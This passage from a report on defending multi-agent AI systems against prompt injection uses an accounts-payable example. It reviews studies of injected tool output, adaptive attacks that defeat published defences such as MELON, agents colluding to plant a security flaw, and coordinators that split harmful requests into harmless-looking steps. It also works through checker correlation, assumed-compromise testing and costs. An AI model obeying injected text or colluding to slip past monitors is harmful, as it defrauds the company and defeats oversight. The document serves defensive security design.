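The term $p^2$ is the probability that both checkers miss a bad request if their errors are independent, and the other term adds the effect of shared mistakes. If each checker misses 10% of bad requests and their errors are independent, 1% get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, $0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.09 = 5.5\%$ get past both. Once one checker has missed a request, the other then has a 55% chance of missing it too, compared with 10% if their errors were independent.

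An attacker can try more than once, so the last column below gives the chance that at least one of 20 attempts gets past both. The calculation treats the attempts as unrelated, which understates the risk to the company because a real attacker learns from failures.

| Correlation | Both miss | At least one success in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 18% |
| 0.07 | 1.6% | 28% |
| 0.39 | 4.5% | 60% |
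| 0.5 | 5.5% | 68% |
| 0.56 | 6.0% | 71% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 88% |

When the checkers have different miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

A weaker second checker may catch more than a strong one if its errors are less similar to the first checker's. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the six leading models were wrong 11% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.44. The small models were wrong 34% of the time. If those error rates applied to bad payments, two leading models would both miss 5.5% of them, while a leading model and a small one would both miss 4.8%.

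The weaker checker comes out slightly ahead, but if it also refused a third of honest payments, it would hold up about 136 of 400 honest invoices, against 44 for a second leading model. The vote counts in the study point to the same trade-off. Adding the five small models to the six leading ones doubled the panel's worth from 1.9 to 3.8 independent votes, yet GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were more accurate by themselves (93.3% against 91.5%).

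### Checking manipulated plans

*PlanFlip* (Wang, 2026) tested checkers against prompt injection by inserting hostile text, disguised as ordinary tool output or a retrieved document, into what a planner read. The four types of attack were meant to change the planner's goal, the order of its steps, the facts it relied on or its role.

One defence had the planner's own model criticise the finished plan. Another had a different model write its own plan from the user's goal, and raised an alarm if the two plans differed too much. The ranges below show the share of attacked runs each defence flagged across the four types of attack.

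| Planner's model | Criticism by the same model | Comparison with another model's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 55–100% | 61–92% |
| GPT-4o | 0–10% | 43–89% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 30–100% | 80–100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 100% |

For GPT-4o, self-criticism missed nearly everything and comparison caught most attacks. For Llama, the picture depends on how the model checked itself. Self-criticism caught most attacks of two types and fewer than half of the other two, but a separate check of whether each step was safe caught none. (Wang's text gives self-criticism a score of zero on Llama, which the detailed results contradict.)

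The last row shows that the comparison method can raise false alarms. It raised an alarm every time for DeepSeek-R1, even though the attacks never altered that model's plans. Two sound plans for the same task can have different steps, and the method counts differences whether or not they are harmful. The rates cover only attacked runs, so some of the alarms for GPT-4o and Llama might also have gone off without an attack.

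It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from using another model, because the self-critic judged a plan that the attacker had already influenced, while the other model saw neither that plan nor the hostile text. A fresh copy of GPT-4o given only the user's goal might have done just as well, but the experiment didn't include one.

Another of Wang's results suggests that a shared model is only part of the explanation. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B rated manipulated plans that the original checkers had accepted, including plans Llama had written. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.94, and they scored the manipulated plans lower than clean ones. Llama could apparently detect problems in its own plans when asked in a different way.

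Wang concludes that using different models is "a security prerequisite" for multi-agent systems. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that a second plan made without the hostile text is a useful comparison. The tested models are also fairly old, and newer ones may check themselves better.

### Opinions and permission limits

Some separations don't need independent judgement. The accounts-payable reader and planner can run on the same model, because an email that deceives both still can't give the reader a payment tool. For dividing authority, two instances of one model count as two parties, as long as the system gives them separate identities and contexts.

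Two AI agents are much less clearly independent parties when one approves the other's work. Suppose a company lets a second agent approve bills that have no purchase order, such as electricity bills. An attacker sends 20 false bills for €100,000 each, and each agent misses 10% of false bills.

| Arrangement | Expected loss | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, independent errors | €20,000 | €2 million |
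| Two agents, correlation 0.5 | €110,000 | €2 million |
| Gate with a €3,000 monthly limit for the electricity supplier | At most €3,000 | €3,000 |

The second agent reduces the expected loss, and reduces it more if its errors are independent of the first agent's. The largest possible loss is still €2 million because both agents could accept all 20 bills. Containment requires a limit stated in advance, and the second agent's judgment isn't such a limit, even if it is usually good.

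The gate enforces its limit even if both agents believe the attacker's emails. It still depends on correct code and on a register of suppliers and limits that the attacker can't edit. A single fault in the code could let every false bill through, so the gate isn't an independent check either. But engineers can test it on chosen inputs, and once they fix a fault, it stays fixed. They can also add a second barrier that works differently, like Jing's sandbox.

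### Choosing a second party

A second opinion is still useful for the many decisions that can't be reduced to a rule in a gate. Changing the checker's input is probably the best first step. An agent that checks a bill against the contract and the meter readings, without seeing the supplier's email, can't follow instructions in that email. The attacker would also have to falsify the company's own records. As with Chrome's critic, the checker has less context, and a planner's explanation shaped by the email could still mislead it.

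The company can easily add a different model to this arrangement, but it should measure the benefit. It could test both models on 200 emails that contain known attacks. If each model misses 20, they would both miss about two of the same emails with independent errors, and about 11 with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors. A result near 11 would mean that the second model adds little, even if it comes from another company.

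Program code won't misread a persuasive email the way a language model does. It can compare account numbers, add up amounts and check dates, though it can't decide whether a complaint is reasonable. Some systems run code only when models disagree. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) mentions one by Akinfaderin and Diallo that runs a logic-checking program when five models split three to two. That saves effort on ordinary questions, but an attack that deceives all five models never triggers the check. In Kohli's main test, the nine-model panel was wrong on 9% of the items on which all its models agreed, so code should check every payment, even when the models agree.

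A person restores separate interests and personal liability, and probably makes different mistakes, but that isn't enough if the person hardly looks at the commands. In Anthropic's comparison, people missed 86% of dangerous commands and the classifier missed 11%. At those rates, requiring both to approve would still let through about 9.5% even if their errors were independent, which is barely better than the classifier alone.

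The same person can be a much better checker with fewer cases and independent evidence, such as a phone call about a supplier's new account number or a meter reading for an unusual electricity bill.

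## Testing containment and counting its cost

Containment is supposed to hold even if the reader agent obeys an attacker completely. A company can therefore test its accounts-payable agents by writing the reader's output directly. Sending hostile emails and counting the payments that go wrong would mostly measure how well the reader's current model resists persuasion, and the result would go out of date as soon as the company changed the model or an attacker found better wording.

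Auditors can do much the same with people. They can learn what a dishonest clerk could steal without finding one, by logging in with a clerk's permissions and seeing which transactions the system accepts.

### A test that assumes compromise

Fokou and Muruaga both tested their gates by sending hostile tool calls straight to them. The same method extends to a whole workflow, one agent at a time:

1. Write down the limit. For the reader, it might be that no money goes to a new account, the company pays no invented debts, and at most €2 million in genuine bills goes out early.
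2. Replace the reader with a program that the tester controls. Give it the reader's login, network access and storage. Connect the rest of the system to a copy of the ledger and a dummy bank.
3. Search for the output that does the most harm. Try the highest and lowest value of every field, then repeated requests, simultaneous requests and sequences that continue the next day.
4. Record the worst write and the worst disclosure, in euros and in records exposed.
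5. Put the reader back, then repeat the test with the planner and with each writer.

The login in step 2 matters because a design can show a boundary that the software doesn't enforce. *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* (Yu, Rabhi and colleagues, 2026) points out that responsibilities are separated only logically unless credentials, privileges and failure domains (the parts that fail together) are separate too. If the reader agent's login also opens the ledger, this test should reveal it quickly.

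| Agent under the tester's control | Worst result if the design works | A fault the test could find |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Up to €2 million in genuine bills paid early | The reader can write to a cache that the payment program uses |
| Planner | The same, plus a slow leak of ledger data | The gate checks each payment but not the total |
| Payment writer | The same early payments | The writer holds the bank password and can pay anyone |
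| Correspondence writer | A real supplier gets the wrong set message | A message has a free-text field |

The slow leak in the second row comes from the planner's choice of message. If the company has eight set messages, each choice conveys three bits. An attacker who is also a supplier could learn an eight-digit balance, about 27 bits, from nine messages. The company can prevent this by having code choose the message based on the event that triggered it.

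A compromised planner can make any request that a reader could cause it to make, so testing the planner also covers the harm that false handovers can do through it. The tester doesn't need to run the planner's model. A payment request contains only an order number, so a program can try every order in the ledger. The tester should also take over agents in pairs, particularly if they share a model, because one email might deceive both.

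If the search finds a loss of €2.3 million, the stated limit is wrong. If the most it finds is €1.8 million, the limit may still be wrong, because the search can miss the worst case, but the company has better evidence for the limit than a count of failed emails would give.

### Attackers who adapt

Blocking a list of known attacks is weak evidence that a defence works, because a real attacker can study the defence and change the attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, the study behind Willison's pessimism about filters, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences. Their automated attacks repeatedly generate hostile texts, score the results and use the best to write the next batch.

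| Defence | Method | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |

Another defence, MELON, runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. If both runs make the same tool call, MELON flags the content as containing an injection. The adaptive attack used a prompt telling the model to ignore the hostile instructions if it was summarising a file, and it succeeded 95% of the time. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

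Nasr and colleagues gave their attacks generous computing power and, in some tests, the detector's confidence scores. Many real attackers would have fewer resources and less information. But an attacker who stands to gain €100,000 can pay for many attempts, and if a defence works only against attackers with few resources, its designers can't state in advance a limit on what an attack could do.

All 12 defences try to influence or screen what a model does, and none divides authority, so their failure isn't evidence against a split. Their failure does mean that a split needs a better test than fixed attacks, which also produced the zeros for type-directed separation.

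The study has since appeared at USENIX Security 2026, a leading security conference, and newer papers have developed both attacks and defences. *CoDeL* (2026) proposes a defence that evolves along with the attacks, while *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) scales up adaptive attacks. *Learning to Inject* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to write injections automatically. The attack works only if the content an agent reads can influence which tools it calls, so it doesn't apply to CaMeL and similar designs, which fix the plan before the agent reads that content. *Learning to Inject* argues that these designs give up much of the flexibility that makes agents useful.

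*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) comes closer to testing a split. It tests attacks on Progent, which applies a policy to tool calls from outside the model. Attack success stayed low, falling from 4.2% to 2.6% under the adaptive attack. This is encouraging, but the paper gives n = 3 and leaves CaMeL and stronger attacks to future work.

### What no successes in 60 attempts proves

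Suppose a tester sends 60 hostile emails and none succeeds. If each email had a 5% chance of success, all 60 would fail with probability

$$0.95^{60} \approx 4.6\%.$$

At the usual 95% confidence level, the true success rate could therefore still be as high as about 5%. After $n$ attempts without a success, the highest plausible rate is approximately $3/n$. The last column below shows what an attacker could do at that rate.

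| Attempts without a success | Highest plausible rate | Chance that at least one of 20 emails succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 64% |
| 300 | 1% | 18% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2% |

These figures apply only to attacks like those in the test. An attacker who invents a new kind isn't drawing from the same pool.

Repeated runs complicate the count because a model can respond differently to the same email. An attack that works one time in ten will fail in a single run 90% of the time, and the tester needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it work. But 60 runs of a few emails are weaker evidence than 60 different emails. If the tester runs six emails ten times each, and results for the same email have a correlation of 0.5, the formula for panels of models applies here too:

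$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{60}{1 + 9 \times 0.5} \approx 11.$$

No successes would then allow a true rate of about 24%.

The gate's output doesn't vary in this way, so each case needs only one run. The uncertainty is about how the gate would handle cases nobody thought to test.

### ORBIT

*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework, built on the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, for testing systems of several agents. Researchers can change the attack, the defence or the arrangement of the agents while holding everything else fixed. The published experiments cover about 90 combinations.

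One of the four defences is a version of the Dual LLM pattern in which the acting model reads the quarantined model's summary of tool outputs. The other three are a warning in the agent's instructions, a monitor that judges each action on its own, and a "guardian" that judges each action in light of earlier ones.

| Threat | Model | No defence | Dual LLM | Best of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
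| User asks a browser agent to do harm | Qwen3-235B | 36% | 9% | 7% |
| User asks for malware | GPT-4o | 11.2% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Compromised coding agent | GPT-5.4 | 72% | 48% | 12% |
| Two colluding coding agents | GPT-5.4 | 30% | 24% | 30% |

The defence cut the figure from 36% to 9%, but a warning did just as well. Most of the change came from refusals at the planning stage, which rose from 14% to 82% of tasks. The defence seems to have made the model more cautious rather than limiting what it could do.

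ORBIT doesn't mark the drop from 72% to 48% as significant. Each figure comes from 50 cases, and the 95% intervals (58–83% and 35–62%) barely overlap, so there is probably some effect. For collusion, the measured change was −6 points, with an interval from −18 to +6, which is compatible with no effect. The summaries also reduced the agents' success rate on coding problems by 9.2 points when there was no attack, because they left out information the acting model needed.

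The test used a weak form of separation, because the quarantined model passes on free text and an attacker who controls it can still write to the model that acts. The threats also have little to do with injection through content. In the first two, the harmful request comes from the user. In the third, the researchers wrote a secret task into the agent's own instructions and let it keep its tools. Colluding agents each add half of a security flaw, and neither half looks suspicious alone. All the attacks used fixed templates, and Hagag and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes the defences look better than they are.

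The software also includes an airline customer-service scenario that more closely matches the split between reader and writer. In one version, a front-line agent can only read and has to ask a manager agent to make any change. Another version has a read-only supervisor and separate specialists for tasks such as bookings and refunds. Researchers can plant prompt injections in what the tools return. The paper describes both arrangements but reports no results for either.

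### One agent against two

*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (Cheng and Tsao, 2026) reports the most direct comparison under prompt injection. Cheng and Tsao, who work for the security company Trend Micro, gave 22,899 different hostile emails from a public Microsoft contest to an agent running gpt-5-mini on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. The agent had to summarise emails or answer questions about them, and each attack was meant to make it send an unauthorised message. The attack worked in 649 cases, or 2.8%.

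They then tried those 649 emails on other designs. In the split version, a reader sees the email but can only store a summary, and an actor sees the summary and can send email. The structured summary has fields for the sender, subject, content and action items.

| Design | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 649 |
| Single agent with a structured summary | 92 |
| Reader and actor | 2 |
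| Reader and actor with a structured summary | 0 |

The split evidently accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks, and the difference between two successes and none could easily be chance. But the comparison starts from attacks that had already worked once on the single agent, and Cheng and Tsao don't report running them on that agent again. If half of them would have failed the second time, the fair comparison is about 325 successes against 2, which is still a large improvement.

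The result is less clear evidence of containment. In the version with no successful attacks, 63.7% of the summaries contained some of the injection, and a code check for suspicious text recorded these but let them through. The actor read these summaries and held the email tool, so preventing the attacks depended on the actor ignoring the injected text. In an assumed-compromise test, the tester would write the summary, and no gate would limit what the actor could then send. The set of attacks was also fixed, and most tasks didn't require the agent to send anything. An actor that never sent email would have scored perfectly, and the paper doesn't report how many legitimate tasks each design completed.

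Dividing the work can also make a system easier to misuse. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave harmful user requests to single agents and to teams. Working alone, a browser agent running GPT-4o completed 10% of the harmful tasks. The rate fell to 5% with a coordinator and one executing agent, but rose to 38% with a coordinator and two specialists. The coordinator broke the request into clicks and form entries that looked harmless to the specialists carrying them out. GPT-5.4 never exceeded 3% on these browser tasks, so better safety training may remove much of the problem.

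These teams divided the work without reducing their total authority. The coordinator could still use every tool through the specialists, and no gate checked the requests. The result is still relevant to accounts payable, where a payment writer that receives only "pay order 8841" can't notice a fraud, so the designer can't rely on it to stop one.

### Lost tasks, extra calls and upkeep

The largest drawback of a strict split is probably that agents complete fewer tasks. ORBIT's loss of 9.2 points is moderate compared with losses of up to 30% for designs like CaMeL and 35 points for the type-restricted bug-fixing agent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* notes that Progent, CaMeL and a third defence blocked too much in realistic tasks on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark.

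Extra model calls add expense and delay. In ORBIT, running 50 coding tasks with a monitor cost about $41, or roughly 82 cents per task, and took two and a half hours. Delay can matter more than the fee. In a test where agents allocated work among themselves, the monitor was so slow that agents running newer models got only about 40% of their turns before time ran out, and the researchers excluded the results. Delay is a bigger problem in live customer chat than in invoice processing, where a ten-minute wait is usually acceptable.

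A checker can also interrupt harmless work without lowering the completion rate. ORBIT's monitor blocked at least one harmless action in 28% of the attack-free coding tasks, and the agents recovered by trying something else. Trying something else is acceptable when an agent is editing code, but it is a reason to stop the session when the gate has just blocked a payment.

Every handover also needs upkeep. If suppliers start sending credit notes, a single agent may handle them without changes, but the split system needs a new document type, a rule in the checking code, instructions for the planner, a rule in the gate and another round of assumed-compromise tests. Some of these changes will contain mistakes, and a mistake in the gate could do more harm than the new task is worth.

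### How widely companies use strict splits

Companies often divide work among agents. Hagag and colleagues note that coordinators with specialised agents resemble deployed systems from Salesforce and Anthropic. Far fewer companies keep untrusted text away from the agent that plans.

Some people claimed in mid-2026 that no mainstream agent product had adopted a strict split. Whether they were right depends on the definition of "strict". If a split only has to separate reading from writing, the claim is false, because GitHub's Agentic Workflows does its writing in a separate job. The claim looks about right if the planner must also never read untrusted content, since GitHub's agent reads bug reports and decides what to do about them, and Chrome's planner reads web pages. ConductorOne's quarantined agents, part of a specialised product, come closer to meeting this second definition, though some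 of them pass on free-text summaries. There seems to be no published count of companies that have built such systems for themselves.

Slow adoption isn't strong evidence that strict splits don't work, because vendors have more reason to improve task completion than containment. Customers notice a failed task at once but may never notice an attack that was prevented.

### Which payments to automate

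Suppose the accounts-payable company receives 2,000 invoices a month, and 1,500 of them match a delivered and unpaid order. An employee spends ten minutes on each and costs €40 an hour. The other figures here are assumptions that a company would replace with its own measurements.

| Per month, for the 1,500 matching invoices | Single agent | Split agents |
|---|---|---|
| Employee time saved if every task succeeds | €10,000 | €10,000 |
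| Tasks that return to an employee | 5%, or €500 | 15%, or €1,500 |
| Running and maintaining the system | €1,000 | €3,000 |
| Net saving | €8,500 | €5,500 |

For these invoices, the split is clearly worth the extra €3,000 a month, or €36,000 a year. Preventing one €100,000 theft about every three years would cover that cost, and the single agent's first round of payments puts €40 million at risk. With the split, the worst outcome is that the company pays €2 million to real suppliers early. At 5% interest, paying it 30 days early costs about €8,200, if the company has the cash.

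On the same assumptions, the split loses money for a smaller company with fewer than about 530 matching invoices a month, and an employee there should go on paying them. Invoices in a fixed electronic format do not justify any agent, since ordinary software can read the order number.

The remaining invoices and requests need separate decisions:

| Payment or request | Who handles it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
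| Invoice that matches a delivered, unpaid order | Split agents and the gate | The company's records supply the amount and account |
| Regular bill without an order, within its monthly limit | Split agents and the gate | The limit caps the loss, for example at €3,000 for electricity |
| Bill without an order, above its limit or with no limit | Employee | Somebody has to check a contract or meter reading |
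| First payment to a changed account | Employee, after the three-day hold | The supplier may still object to the change |
| New supplier, changed bank details or new exemption from order matching | Employees only | Each one alters the records that the gate relies on |

The total of the monthly limits also matters. If 30 suppliers without purchase orders each have a limit of €2,000, a compromised reader could get up to €60,000 in false bills paid in a month. A company unwilling to risk that much can lower the limits or send some of the suppliers' bills to an employee.

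Agents can still help with the payments that employees handle, for instance by finding the contract. Requests in the last row shouldn't be automated even if the agents handle thousands of them correctly in tests, because a single false entry makes the gate treat later fraudulent payments as valid.

The company should repeat the assumed-compromise test whenever it changes a tool, a field or a rule in the gate. If the test shows a loss above the stated limit, an employee handles that type of payment again until the company fixes the fault.
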